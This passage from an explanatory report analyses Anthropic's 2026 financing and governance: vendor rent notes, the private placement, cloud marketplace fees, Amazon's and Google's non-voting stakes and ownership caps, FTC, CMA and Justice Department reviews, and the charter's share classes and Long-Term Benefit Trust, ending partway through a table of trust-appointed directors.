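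Under this arrangement, Anthropic can give Broadcom a note for a quarter's rent when it falls due, so Broadcom provides credit without advancing any cash. The note carries 9% interest a year, or 13% if Anthropic issues it during what the contract calls a breach period. Anthropic adds the interest to the debt each quarter. A $1 billion note would grow to about $1.56 billion after five years at 9%, or about $1.90 billion at 13%. The notes can also convert into Anthropic shares, so unpaid rent could increase Broadcom's stake.

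With $117 billion of new cash, Anthropic has little reason to borrow at 9%, so it will probably treat the notes as insurance against a bad year. But Anthropic warned in its prospectus that certain defaults could make a large part of the remaining rent due immediately and limit its use of the notes to pay it. The notes might therefore be hard to use in the kind of crisis Anthropic would want them for. Anthropic has also put cash into a restricted account for Broadcom's benefit and may have to add more.

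Banks and an investment firm are taking on another part of the cost. Broadcom's *Bank of America, Blackstone, Citi and Morgan Stanley Announce Landmark $63 Billion* (2026) announced a new company that will buy Broadcom's chips, mostly with borrowed money, and lease them to Anthropic. Broadcom receives the sale price without waiting for years of rent. In exchange, it supports the chips' resale value, up to the amount of the loans that are repaid first. If the chips lose value faster than the lenders expect, Broadcom may have to make up part of the difference.

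### The private placement

On 20 November 2026, seven companies bought $26 billion of Anthropic's shares in a private placement (a sale to chosen buyers) alongside its public offering. Google and Nvidia paid $10 billion each, AMD paid $2.5 billion, and Broadcom, Microsoft and the memory maker Micron paid $1 billion each. An arm of TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures most advanced AI chips, paid $500 million. All seven received shares without ordinary votes.

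Together the seven bought 2.4% of the company. Anthropic paid its banks no fee on these shares, which saved it about $176 million at the rate it paid on the public offering. The buyers were not bound by the usual agreement not to sell for some months, although securities law still restricts the resale of privately sold shares.

Much of the $26 billion replaced financing that Google and AMD had already agreed to provide. Google's purchase reduced the amount Anthropic could still request from Google from $20 billion to $10 billion. AMD's $2.5 billion counted toward the $5 billion it had already promised, so AMD will owe nothing more until its deliveries pass the milestones that would have released the first half. Anthropic received $12.5 billion earlier than planned and no longer has to meet conditions for it, but it gave up the same amount of future financing.

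At most $13.5 billion was therefore new. Nvidia had agreed in late 2025 to invest up to $10 billion, and it paid the same amount in the placement. Cape Fear Advisors treats the payment as fulfilling that agreement, but says this is its own inference. If it is right, only $3.5 billion of the $26 billion went beyond earlier promises.

The smaller purchases make more sense as part of a supply relationship than as a way to gain influence. TSMC paid $500 million for less than 0.05% of Anthropic. Micron is one of only three companies that make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, and TSMC has a long waiting list for its most advanced production. Owning shares gives both companies a small reason to want Anthropic's orders filled.

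### Selling Claude through rivals

Cloud companies also bring customers to Anthropic. A bank that already rents computers from AWS can buy Claude through the same account, without a separate bill. This helps large organisations, which may take months to approve a new supplier. Anthropic signs the contract with the customer and pays the cloud company a fee.

Such marketplaces supplied roughly 44% of Anthropic's revenue between January and September 2026, up from 11% in 2023, Lichtenberg reports. The 2026 share is about $14.6 billion. The share may already be falling, since EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google’s $10 Billion Option* (2026) gives 48% for the first half of the year, which implies about 40% for the third quarter.

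The fees seem to be high. Bloomberg reported that fees to these partners rose by $2.7 billion in the first half of 2026. Marketplace sales in those six months came to about $7.8 billion. If all the fees relate to these sales, the increase alone means that Amazon, Google and Microsoft keep at least 34 cents of every dollar customers spend on Claude through their marketplaces.

All three companies also sell AI models of their own. Google offers Gemini to many of the businesses that Anthropic hopes to win, and Amazon has a family of models called Nova. Anthropic states in its prospectus that its cloud partners "simultaneously serve as our investors, customers, distribution partners, and competitors", and that the resulting conflicts of interest are "difficult to fully anticipate or mitigate". It gives several examples:

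- Cloud companies can see Anthropic's prices and commercial terms on their own platforms.
- What they learn about Anthropic's operations could help them improve competing products.
- When chips are scarce, they might serve themselves first, or serve another AI developer in which they have invested.

Companies list almost anything that could go wrong in this part of a prospectus, so the warnings are not evidence that Amazon or Google has done any of these things. But Lina Khan, who opened an inquiry into such partnerships when she chaired the US Federal Trade Commission, told Axios in November 2026 that the stakes create "the deep kind of conflicts" that had worried regulators.

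The cloud companies also have a reason to treat Anthropic well, since every sale of Claude earns them a fee and supports the value of their stakes in Anthropic. When a customer chooses Claude over Gemini, Google loses a sale but still earns money from Claude. Google might therefore be content to let the two models compete, at least while Gemini is not losing badly.

### How the gains reached the investors' accounts

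So far, Amazon has gained far more from its Anthropic shares than it can expect to earn from its computing contract. On 30 September 2026 it valued its Anthropic holdings at $238.7 billion, roughly $220 billion more than it had paid. At AWS's usual margin, as estimated above, the contract would earn about $42 billion over ten years. The share gain exists only on paper, but it gives Amazon a strong interest in Anthropic's market value and less reason to charge Anthropic high prices for chips.

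*Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) explains that Amazon records the gain in two ways. At the end of September, Amazon held $92.5 billion of preferred shares and $146.2 billion of convertible notes.

Amazon valued its preferred shares in Anthropic at the latest price paid for similar shares. When a funding round set a higher price, Amazon recorded the increase as profit. From January to September 2026, Amazon booked gains of $62.9 billion on private investments, and Anthropic accounted for most of them. The value barely changed in a quarter without a new round, and the adjustment for the third quarter was only $39 million.

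Amazon estimates the current value of the notes every quarter. It records the gains in other comprehensive income, a separate part of its accounts that isn't included in its reported profit.

These rules can make Amazon's profits a misleading measure of its business. In the third quarter of 2026, AWS's operating income rose 55%, but Amazon's net income fell 2.4%. Amazon said the main reason was that its profit a year earlier had included $9.5 billion of gains on Anthropic.

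Anthropic records the same notes as a debt, and their rise in value caused the $94 billion charge in its accounts. Anthropic valued the notes at $130.5 billion, $15.7 billion less than Amazon did on the same day. Part of the gap may reflect different accounting methods, since the value of a debt in the borrower's books depends on the borrower's own credit.

Alphabet has reported an unrealised gain of $117 billion on its private stake, but in its filings it attributes the gains largely to "a private company" and doesn't name Anthropic.

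Both investors can now check their estimates against a public share price. A $10 fall in that price would cut the value of Amazon's existing shares by about $19 billion, nearly as much as Amazon's net income for the third quarter. Amazon needs cash to build data centres, and these gains provide none unless it sells its shares or borrows against them. In the year to September 2026, Amazon spent $42.4 billion more than its operations brought in, mainly because of investment in AI infrastructure.

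### Is the money going in a circle?

Critics call this kind of financing circular. An investor's cash goes to Anthropic, returns to the investor as payment for computing, and makes the investor's cloud business appear to grow faster. Anthropic's growth then supports a higher share price, and the investor reports the gain on its stake as profit. Outsiders can't easily tell how much of the apparent boom comes from customer demand for AI and how much from companies financing each other.

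The worry extends to people who own no AI shares. In *Policy Experts Discuss Anthropic and the Generative-AI Economy’s Financing Web* (2026), the Roosevelt Institute asked three researchers what the industry's circular financing would mean for all Americans in a downturn. Robert Leitao of the investment bank Rothschild & Co told Reuters that there was "quite a concentrated bet" on two companies earning enough to support all the financing.

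Suppliers respond that demand is real and exceeds what they can build. Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, said in October 2026 that the need for AI computing was growing at an extraordinary pace. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told investors that customers take new capacity almost as soon as Amazon installs it. Both companies sell computing, so these statements alone are weak evidence, but Anthropic's figures give them some support.

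Anthropic's compute and infrastructure costs were roughly double its revenue in the first half of 2025, according to Zinner. Investors had to cover the difference, so the charge of circularity was apt. A year later, those costs had fallen to 55% of a much larger revenue, so customers' payments more than covered them. Amazon and Google have invested $51 billion in Anthropic, which owes them at least $231 billion. Even if every dollar they invested came back to them, at least $180 billion would have to come from elsewhere.

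Some of Anthropic's revenue comes from its investors, since Amazon, Google and Microsoft buy Claude for their own use and products. The more serious danger is that Anthropic, even with real customers, grows too slowly to meet its commitments. Telephone-equipment makers such as Lucent had a similar problem in the late 1990s, when they lent young telephone companies money to buy their equipment. Many of those companies had paying subscribers but could not repay their loans when growth slowed, and the equipment makers lost both the loans and the customers.

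Broadcom looks more exposed to a slowdown at Anthropic than Amazon does. It has promised to lend to its own customer, has guaranteed part of the value of its own chips, and expects Anthropic to be its largest compute customer in 2027. Cape Fear Advisors calculates that Anthropic's average yearly commitment equals about 39% of Broadcom's revenue but only 1.5% of Amazon's. A slowdown would cost Amazon a great deal on its Anthropic shares but would hardly threaten its business.

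### Do several suppliers make Anthropic less dependent?

Anthropic runs Claude on Trainium, TPUs, and processors from Nvidia and AMD. In its prospectus, quoted in *Amazon, Google and Microsoft hold $269bn of Anthropic compute contracts* (Rijo, 2026), Anthropic says it manages them "as a single, fungible pool", meaning that it can move work from one kind to another. If this is accurate, no single supplier can shut Claude down, and Anthropic can make suppliers compete for its business when it needs more capacity.

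In the third quarter of 2026, demand exceeded Anthropic's long-term capacity, and the company was able to buy $5 billion of extra computing on a short-term basis. This flexibility was expensive. In *Anthropic, Amended*, Cape Fear Advisors (2026) calculates that compute and infrastructure took 58 cents of each dollar of revenue that quarter, up from 48 cents the quarter before.

Moving work also does not reduce the minimum payments. If Amazon became a difficult partner, Anthropic could run more of Claude on TPUs, but it would still owe Amazon at least $110 billion. Anthropic has the most freedom while it is growing, because it can place new work wherever it likes. If growth stopped, it would still owe minimum payments to three cloud companies.

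The suppliers also share technology and manufacturers. Google helped design the TPUs that Anthropic leases from Broadcom, so about $247 billion of commitments under two different names depend on Google's technology or cloud. TSMC makes advanced chips for nearly all the designers, and the supply of high-bandwidth memory depends on Micron, Samsung and SK hynix. A war over Taiwan or a memory shortage would affect all the suppliers at once.

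Some of the smaller suppliers may not deliver at all. Of the $895.4 billion of commitments that Anthropic reported at the start of November, about $213.8 billion was subject to termination rights or to conditions such as the supplier obtaining money, buildings or permits. A contract with the cloud company Lambda would lose $34.9 billion of its value if Lambda failed to secure a lease on its site. If lenders became nervous about AI, the small suppliers would suffer first, and Anthropic would have to rely more on Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which can pay for construction themselves.

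Anthropic can leave SpaceX more easily than any other supplier, but SpaceX can end the deal just as easily, and it sells a competing model, Grok. If SpaceX left, Anthropic would have 90 days to replace capacity that would cost about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery. SpaceX would also lose revenue. Bloomberg reported that Anthropic was the unnamed customer behind about a third of SpaceX's third-quarter revenue.

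Using several suppliers therefore protects Anthropic best against a dispute with one of them, and much less against a general shortage or a fall in its own sales. The large cloud companies still need Anthropic less than it needs them. Anthropic's commitments average about 2% of Microsoft's yearly revenue and 4% of Alphabet's. Its payments to Amazon and Google alone average $27.5 billion a year, about 40% of its annualized third-quarter revenue. The suppliers' contracts also give them rights that their non-voting shares do not, such as deferring a promised investment or demanding rent early after a default. Zinner notes that these rights are not evidence that any supplier has used them to pressure Anthropic.

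## Do Amazon's and Google's stakes in Anthropic amount to control?

Amazon and Google together own 28% of Anthropic, but neither can vote for its directors, so they have no control in the sense of choosing who runs the company. Competition law also covers weaker forms of control, such as the ability to influence a company's policy through a mix of shares, contracts and dependence. The UK's competition authority found no such influence in Google's case in 2024 and never decided the question for Amazon. The US authority published concerns about both partnerships without reaching a legal conclusion.

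### What Class N shares carry

Amazon and Google hold Class N stock, which has the same claim on dividends and sale value as the Class A shares that the public bought, but different voting and conversion rights. According to Anthropic's prospectus, each Class A share has one vote, while Class N shares have none "except as otherwise required by law".

That exception is narrow. Delaware law gives each class of stock a separate vote on any charter amendment that would worsen that class's rights. If Anthropic wanted to pay lower dividends on Class N shares than on Class A shares, for example, holders of a majority of the Class N shares would have to agree. Amazon and Google own most of them, so together they could block the change. The exception gives them no say over who sits on the board or when Anthropic releases a model.

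Class N holders also keep the rights that all Delaware stockholders have, whether or not they can vote. They can ask to inspect certain company records for a proper purpose, and they can sue. Amazon's stake is about 80,000 times the $2 million needed to challenge how a listed public benefit corporation balances its duties, so Amazon could argue in court that Anthropic's board had neglected its shareholders.

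Amazon and Google gave up less power by accepting Class N stock than the size of their stakes suggests. Zinner explains that the general shareholder vote elects only three of Anthropic's seven directors, and that the founders' special share carries 50.1% of that vote. If Amazon and Google held Class A shares instead, together they would have about 14% of the vote. They could cast visible protest votes, but the founders could still outvote them for all three seats.

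Amazon can't vote its Class N shares, but they generally convert into voting Class A shares when sold to an unaffiliated buyer. Amazon therefore can't gain votes by moving its shares to a subsidiary, but if it sold its whole stake, the buyers would have about 9% of the general vote. A sale on the open market would spread those votes over thousands of funds and individuals, while a private sale could give them all to one buyer and make it the largest outside voter in the company. This gives Amazon some power to decide who votes.

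### Board seats, observers and information

An investor without votes can still negotiate a board seat or the right to appoint an observer, who attends meetings and receives the board's papers but does not vote. Anthropic said in August 2024 that Amazon had neither, and court documents that became public in March 2025 showed the same for Google. Microsoft, by contrast, had an observer on OpenAI's board from late 2023 until July 2024, when it gave up the role while competition authorities were examining the partnership.

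American law gives Amazon and Google a good reason not to take seats on Anthropic's board, because both sell models that compete with Claude. The Clayton Act, the main US statute on mergers and shareholdings between companies, generally bars the same person from serving as a director or officer of two competing corporations. The authorities also apply the rule when a company places different representatives on the two boards.

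Rijo lists an investors' rights agreement among the contracts that Anthropic published with its prospectus. It is separate from Anthropic's financing agreements with Amazon, Google and Broadcom. In a private company, such an agreement usually entitles large investors to regular financial statements. That right normally ends when the company goes public and starts publishing quarterly reports. Investors often keep the right to make the company register their shares so that they can sell them freely.

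Because Amazon and Google supply Anthropic's computing capacity, they know things that a shareholder would not, such as how much capacity it rents from them and when its use rises. This may allow them to guess that Anthropic is training a large model. They do not seem to have a right to the models themselves. While Lina Khan led the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), The Information reported that neither company had access to Claude's weights, the numbers that training produces and that determine how a model behaves. Microsoft did have access to the weights of OpenAI's GPT-4, and could have used them to recreate much of OpenAI's software. Claude runs in Amazon's and Google's data centres, so the restriction depends on contracts and security measures rather than on physical distance.

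Non-voting shares also change what Anthropic has to disclose about its investors. US rules define a company's principal holders and related persons by their voting securities. Cape Fear Advisors point out that Anthropic's largest business relationships therefore fall outside the prospectus sections on dealings with insiders. Investors can still find the terms of the Amazon and Google agreements, which Anthropic describes at length elsewhere in the document. The definition could matter more inside the company, because boards commonly require independent directors to approve dealings with related persons, and a holder of 14.6% without votes might not count as a related person.

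### Why Amazon can own 14.6% under a 12% cap

Amazon's convertible notes date from its 2023 and 2024 investments. Technopolis News' *Amazon and Google to hold nearly 30% of Anthropic after IPO* (2026) gives conversion prices of about $2.09 and $5.05 a share, depending on the year of the note. At the offer price of $83, each dollar lent had become a claim on about $40 of stock at the lower conversion price and about $16 at the higher one.

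Amazon cannot convert its notes if doing so would take its stake above 12%. Yet it owns 14.6% of Anthropic's outstanding shares, and some of its notes converted at the public offering. Share counts that Cape Fear Advisors take from the final prospectus help explain the apparent contradiction.

| | Amazon's shares | Share of outstanding stock |
|---|---|---|
| From its preferred shares | 1.64 billion | 12.4% |
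| After some notes converted at the offering | 1.94 billion | 14.6% |
| If all the remaining notes converted | 3.48 billion | 23.6% |

The cap must be based on a total larger than outstanding stock. If it were based on outstanding stock, Amazon's preferred shares alone would have put Amazon over the limit and none of its notes could have converted, but some converted into 293 million shares. If conversion stopped exactly at the limit, the total was about 16.1 billion shares, since 1.94 billion is 12% of that.

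After the offering, Anthropic had 13.2 billion shares outstanding and 18.1 billion fully diluted, or 16.6 billion excluding Amazon's remaining notes. The cap implies a total of 16.1 billion, which is close to that last figure, so it probably counts most of the employee options and awards that have not yet become shares. Amazon owns 12% of that wider total and 14.6% of the shares outstanding.

The cap gives Anthropic limited protection because Amazon had the power to waive it for the offering, though it chose not to. Amazon may have kept the cap partly because a 23.6% stake in a competitor would probably have drawn more attention from regulators. It may also have preferred the financial safety of being a lender, since lenders are repaid before shareholders if a company fails.

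Amazon can also collect nearly all the value of its notes over time without exceeding the cap, which limits only how much of Anthropic it can hold at once. The remaining notes convert at the end of each quarter, as far as the cap allows. If Amazon sells 100 million shares, it makes room to convert notes into roughly 100 million more. Its stake stays the same, and the shares it sold become voting stock held by others.

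At maturity, Anthropic repays any unconverted notes in cash. The notes originally totalled $6.2 billion, and the unconverted part was a claim on stock worth $128 billion at the offer price. Unless Anthropic's shares lose nearly all their value, Amazon will want to convert before then, either by selling shares to make room under the cap or by waiving it.

### Google's 15% limit

Documents that Anthropic submitted in an antitrust case about Google's search engine revealed that Google owned 14% of Anthropic and could own no more than 15%, the New York Times reported in March 2025. They also showed that Google had no voting rights, board seats or board observers, and that it would lend Anthropic another $750 million that September through convertible debt.

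Cape Fear Advisors give the exact limit on Google's stake as 14.99%. A figure just below 15% suggests that the lawyers had a legal threshold in mind, and at least two would fit. Delaware law can block a merger between a company and an investor for three years after the investor reaches 15% of the votes. Under its guidance, the UK's competition authority may examine any shareholding of 15% or more for signs of influence. Both thresholds mainly concern voting shares, so holding non-voting stock gives Google an extra margin.

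Under the agreement for Google's $10 billion share purchase in November 2026, Google would have received fewer shares if the purchase had taken it over its ownership threshold, and the rest of its money would have gone into a convertible note, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (2026). Google ended up with 13.4%, which was below the threshold. If it also invested the $10 billion that Anthropic can still request, at $83 a share, its stake would rise to about 14.2%.

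### Influence without votes

Contracts can give an investor power that its shares do not. Lichtenberg compares the Class N arrangement with Microsoft's 1997 investment in Apple, when Apple was close to running out of money. Microsoft bought $150 million of non-voting shares. In the same deal, Apple made Microsoft's Internet Explorer the default browser on its computers, and Microsoft promised to keep making Office for the Mac. A federal judge later found that Microsoft had threatened to cancel Mac Office to make Apple favour Internet Explorer. Microsoft had this leverage without any votes at Apple because Apple depended heavily on Office.

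Amazon and Google have three possible sources of influence of this kind over Anthropic:

- **Capacity.** Some of the capacity that Amazon has promised depends on generations of Trainium chips that were not yet in use when the companies signed, so Amazon's delivery schedule affects when Anthropic can train its next models.
- **Milestones.** Part of both companies' promised investment still depends on milestones.
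- **Resale.** The cloud marketplaces collect customers' payments for Claude before passing them on to Anthropic. These sales averaged about $1.6 billion a month in the first nine months of 2026, so a dispute could delay a large amount of Anthropic's income.

A supplier can pressure a customer without making a threat, because a customer whose chips arrive late may never learn why. But having contractual rights over a customer does not prove that a supplier uses them this way. Nearly every large supply contract sets delivery dates and remedies for missed payments, and both sides may follow these terms for ten years without a dispute.

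Amazon would also hurt itself by harming Anthropic. A 1.5% fall in Anthropic's share price would cost Amazon more than $4 billion on its shares and notes, about as much as it might earn in a year from the computing contract.

This argument is much weaker for pressure that would raise the share price. If Amazon wanted Anthropic to release models sooner or sell to more customers, it would benefit as supplier, reseller and shareholder. Such pressure is also more worrying for a company with a safety mission. An investor can also go to the government. *Amazon voiced concerns about Anthropic AI models before US government’s crackdown* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive did so in June 2026, raising security concerns about Anthropic's models.

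### The FTC's study of the partnerships

The government can challenge a stake under American merger law without proving control. The Clayton Act prohibits a company from acquiring any part of another company's stock if doing so may substantially reduce competition. In 1957 the Supreme Court found that du Pont's 23% stake in General Motors broke this law because it gave the chemical company an advantage over other suppliers of car paint and fabrics.

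The du Pont case resembles Amazon's position because du Pont was also a supplier that owned part of a large customer. But du Pont's shares, unlike Amazon's, carried votes. The law also exempts stock bought solely for investment, though a company that expects to sell Anthropic $11 billion of computing a year might have trouble relying on that exemption.

Companies generally have to notify US authorities before making large purchases of voting shares, but not before buying non-voting ones. Amazon and Google could therefore invest billions of dollars without first waiting for the authorities to review their investments.

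The FTC opened its inquiry into these partnerships in January 2024 by sending orders to Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI. It used a power that lets it demand information for a study without accusing anyone of breaking the law. A year later, the FTC (2025) issued a staff report on three partnerships: Microsoft's with OpenAI, and Amazon's and Google's with Anthropic.

The staff found several kinds of rights and obligations, which varied from one partnership to another:

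- The cloud companies held significant equity and certain rights to a share of the developers' revenue.
- They had some rights to be consulted, to exercise control or to demand exclusivity.
- The developers had to spend a large part of the investment on the investor's own cloud services.
- The partners shared computing resources, technology, and technical and financial information.

The staff were concerned that the partnerships could make it harder for other AI companies to get computing capacity and skilled engineers, make it more expensive for a developer to change cloud suppliers, and give the cloud companies sensitive information that their competitors could not obtain.

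The report's finding about control rights is the most relevant to Anthropic's independence but also the hardest to apply to the company. To protect confidential business information, the report often does not identify which partnership contained a particular right. The strongest rights it describes may be Microsoft's rather than Amazon's or Google's, because Microsoft's agreement with OpenAI was much closer than either of Anthropic's, with an exclusive cloud contract for several years and extensive rights to OpenAI's technology.

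The concern about changing suppliers now applies more to Anthropic's contracts than to its technology. Anthropic can move Claude between several kinds of chip, but it agreed to most of its minimum payments to Amazon and Google after the report.

The FTC did not bring a case after the study. Andrew Ferguson, a commissioner who had dissented from part of the report, became the agency's chairman three days after it came out.

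### The UK merger decisions

The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) recognises three levels of control. The highest is a controlling interest, which usually means a majority of the votes. The next is de facto control, where an investor without a majority decides the company's policy in practice. The lowest is material influence, the ability to affect the company's policy significantly. The CMA can review a deal that first gives an investor material influence, and any later deal that moves the investor up a level.

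The CMA considers board representation, commercial agreements and financial dependence as well as votes, so holding only non-voting shares does not rule out influence. Even if the CMA finds influence, it can act only when the target's UK sales or the companies' combined share of a UK market is large enough.

| Partnership | Decision | What the CMA found |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon and Anthropic | September 2024 | UK sales and market share too small for a review; no finding on influence |
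| Alphabet and Anthropic | November 2024 | Google had not gained material influence |
| Microsoft and OpenAI | March 2025 | Microsoft had material influence from 2019, but had not moved up to de facto control |

The Amazon decision is the least informative about control because the CMA found that the deal did not qualify for review, so it did not need to decide whether Amazon could influence Anthropic. At the time, the CMA could review a deal based on sales only if the target's UK turnover was above £70 million, and Anthropic's was lower. Amazon and Anthropic also did not have a combined 25% share of the UK supply of any relevant product or service.

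The CMA did assess whether Google had material influence over Anthropic. It considered Google's shares and loans together with its agreements to supply computing and distribute Claude, and concluded that they did not give Google such influence. Anthropic was free to use other clouds and was already working closely with Amazon.

The Microsoft decision shows that an investor can have material influence without ordinary votes. The CMA opened its inquiry in December 2023, shortly after OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman and then took him back with Microsoft's support. It concluded that Microsoft's influence began in 2019, when Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI and became its exclusive cloud supplier. The CMA still had to decide whether Microsoft had since gained de facto control.

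The inquiry took more than a year, during which OpenAI began to get computing power from other companies and became less dependent on Microsoft. The CMA concluded that Microsoft did not control OpenAI and closed the case. Joel Bamford, who was in charge of mergers at the CMA, warned that the decision meant only that UK merger law did not apply, not that the partnership raised no concerns.

By 2026 the CMA's reason for dropping the Amazon case was out of date. The turnover threshold is now £100 million (about $130 million). Anthropic would reach that threshold if UK customers provided 0.2% of its revenue at the third-quarter pace, and they almost certainly provide more.

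The CMA's finding on Google is also dated. It covered an investment of a few billion dollars, but by November 2026 Google had put in about $33 billion and Anthropic owed it far more in future payments. Anthropic also had more suppliers and much more cash than in 2024, however, so the larger relationship does not necessarily give Google more influence. Neither Google nor Amazon has the exclusive position that Microsoft had at OpenAI. If the CMA looked again, Amazon would probably be the harder case, because it is Anthropic's main training partner and the CMA has never ruled on its influence.

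The CMA normally has four months after a deal closes or becomes public to send it for a full investigation. The CMA could therefore challenge Google's November share purchase until about March 2027 if it believed the purchase had given Google material influence over Anthropic.

### The attempt to make Google sell

The US Justice Department came closest to separating Anthropic from one of its large investors. In August 2024 a federal judge, Amit Mehta, ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in online search. As a remedy, the department asked the court in November to make Google sell its Chrome browser and its stakes in AI companies whose products might compete with search, which would have included Anthropic.

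The department was concerned about future competition because people increasingly ask AI systems questions they would once have typed into a search engine. If Google owned part of the companies making those systems, it might profit when they replaced its search engine, or be able to slow that replacement. Even a purely financial stake can weaken Google's reasons to compete, so this argument does not depend on Google controlling Anthropic.

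Anthropic opposed the sale, telling the court that forcing Google out would damage its ability to raise money and help its larger competitors, including Google. The argument served Google's interests, but Anthropic had strong reasons of its own to make it. At the $61.5 billion valuation of March 2025, a 14% stake was worth about $8.6 billion, more than twice what Anthropic raised from investors in that month's funding round. If forced to sell, Google would have been looking for buyers at the same time as Anthropic, and probably at a lower price.

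The Justice Department dropped the demand in March 2025. It said evidence from Anthropic and others had persuaded it that banning AI investments could have unintended consequences, and it asked instead for advance notice of future investments. Mehta's decision on remedies that September let Google keep both Chrome and its stake in Anthropic.

The episode shows how hard it is to undo a large investment once a company depends on it. Even after the government had won its case against Google, Anthropic asked that Google be allowed to keep its stake.

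### Khan's criticism and the companies' answers

Khan's criticism, made to Axios in November 2026, was about conflicts of interest. That is different from alleging control, because a shareholder can have such conflicts without ever voting.

The companies' main public statements about control date from the UK inquiries of 2024. Amazon said that it had no board seat or decision-making power at Anthropic, and that Anthropic was free to work with other suppliers. Google said that Anthropic was free to use other cloud providers, and that Google did not demand exclusive rights to Anthropic's technology. Anthropic described itself as an independent company whose partnerships did not weaken its governance.

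The evidence since then largely supports these answers. The shares have no ordinary votes, and Anthropic has signed large contracts with several competing suppliers. But the answers don't address Khan's objection, much of which Anthropic concedes in its prospectus. Internal barriers between a cloud company's divisions would deal with such conflicts more directly than limits on the shares it holds.

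By early December 2026, neither the American nor the British authorities had ordered Amazon or Google to reduce its stake. The FTC opened a new investigation of Anthropic and OpenAI on 30 September, but it does not concern how investors treat the two companies. Ruberry (2026), in *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms*, describes its subject as possible harm to consumers. Curi (2026), in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*, reports that the agency demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives on 26 October, the day the company filed its prospectus.

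## How do charters and trusts limit what investors can decide?

Under Anthropic's charter, investors can own most of the company without choosing any of its directors. The holders of two special shares decide who sits on the seven-member board. The Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), whose trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic, holds one share and elects four directors. A company belonging to the seven founders holds the other and normally decides who fills the remaining three seats.

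### Five classes of shares

The classes took their present form when Anthropic listed in November 2026.

| Class | Holder | Votes | Economic rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the founders and most earlier investors | One per share, together 49.9% of the general vote | Full |
| N | Mainly strategic investors | None, except where the law requires them | Full |
| F | The founders' company (one share) | 50.1% of the general vote | None |
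| T | The trust (one share) | Elects and removes four of the seven directors | None |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters | None |

The general vote covers the three board seats the trust does not fill and other stockholder decisions, such as mergers. The founders' 50.1% of this vote is fixed. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that Anthropic could sell billions of new Class A shares without reducing it. The founders would also keep it if they gave away 98% of their own stock, according to *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026).

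Class E, the most unusual of the five, gives employees a say that does not depend on how much stock they own. Rijo reports that they lose it if they join a competitor.

Investors had more power before the listing. According to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), holders of voting preferred shares elected their own director, Yasmin Razavi of Spark Capital, and issuing certain new stock without that director's approval triggered protections against dilution. The new charter moved that seat to the general vote, which the founders control.

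The founders' voting power is recent. In August 2026, The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reported that Anthropic's leaders would get extra votes for the first time. In September, the company asked its shareholders to approve the change, according to The Information. Existing investors were being asked to give up power just before an offering that would let them sell their shares at a large profit.

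### An election for all seven seats

Suppose all seven board seats come up for election on the same day, just after Anthropic has held back a profitable model. One investor has bought 30% of the Class A shares to force a change, which would cost more than $200 billion at the offer price.

The trust fills four seats, and nobody else has a vote on them. The investor can compete only for the other three, where the votes divide roughly as follows:

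| Voter | Share of the general vote |
|---|---|
| The founders' Class F share | 50.1% |
| The founders' own Class A shares | about 9% |
| The dissident investor | 15% |
| All other Class A holders | about 26% |

The investor has 30% of 49.9%, or about 15% of the votes. Even if every other outside shareholder voted with it, they would together have about 41% and would lose all three seats. In a company with one vote per share, a 30% stake is often enough to win because many small shareholders never vote. British takeover rules treat 30% of the votes as control for this reason.

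A takeover would be just as hard. Under Delaware law, a merger generally needs approval from the board and then the stockholders. Even a bidder that bought every Class A share on the market would have to persuade the board, where the trust chooses the majority, and then the founders.

The trust controls four seats, but Zinner notes that one of them requires additional approval. Whoever can withhold that approval can stop the trust from filling the seat it needs for a majority.

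Shareholders can still sue or sell. If many of them sell, the falling share price makes it more expensive for Anthropic to raise money and reduces the value of its employees' stock. This gives them some influence over the company's decisions even though they can't win an election.

### When the founders disagree or leave

A majority of the founders decides how to vote the Class F share. With all seven in the founders' company, four of them can commit the whole 50.1%. The chief executive, Dario Amodei, and his sister Daniela, Anthropic's president, would need two other founders to join them.

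If no majority of the founders agrees, the Class F votes divide in the same proportions as the Class A votes. Suppose three founders support a merger, three oppose it and one abstains. If the Class A votes divide 60 to 40 in favour, so do the Class F votes, and the merger passes with 60% of the general vote. A dissident with 30% of Class A would then have 30% of the general vote rather than 15%. Because a deadlock leaves the decision to the Class A holders, the founders have a strong reason to settle their differences privately.

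The Class F share lapses after the company has had fewer than three founders remaining for 90 days. Until then, each time a founder leaves, fewer people share the same voting power. With three left, two of them can direct 50.1% of the vote.

After the share lapses, Class A holders will elect the three general seats. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* explains that the board will then divide into three groups of similar size, each serving a three-year term. If the general seats are spread across the groups, an investor with a majority of Class A would need three annual meetings to win them all. The trust would still elect the other four seats, because its share doesn't expire.

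### Shares set aside for public purposes

In October 2026 Anthropic announced a Public Benefit Fund and put 846.8 million Class N shares into it, about 5% of the company, worth about $70 billion at the offer price. *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the fund will donate to charities and may also help people directly, such as workers who lose their jobs to AI. The fund is separate from the trust.

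Class N shares have no ordinary votes, so the fund changes who benefits from Anthropic's success but not who controls the company. The fund also benefits from a high share price, because the amount it can give away depends on that price.

The founders have each pledged to give away 80% of their Anthropic equity, but a donor can keep the right to vote donated shares. Rijo found that two irrevocable agreements published with the prospectus let Dario Amodei vote shares belonging to two charities. These votes are in addition to the founders' 50.1%.

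### How the trust gained its majority

Anthropic created Class T stock when it closed its Series C round in May 2023. The board then had five seats. The trust would elect one director at first, then two and eventually three, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023). Each increase depended on time or fundraising milestones, so large investments could make investors lose control of the board sooner. Anthropic promised that the trust would elect a majority within four years in any case.

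The board later grew to seven seats, and in February 2026 the trust gained the right to elect four of them. It had filled the seats one at a time:

| Appointed | Director | Background |
|---|---|---|
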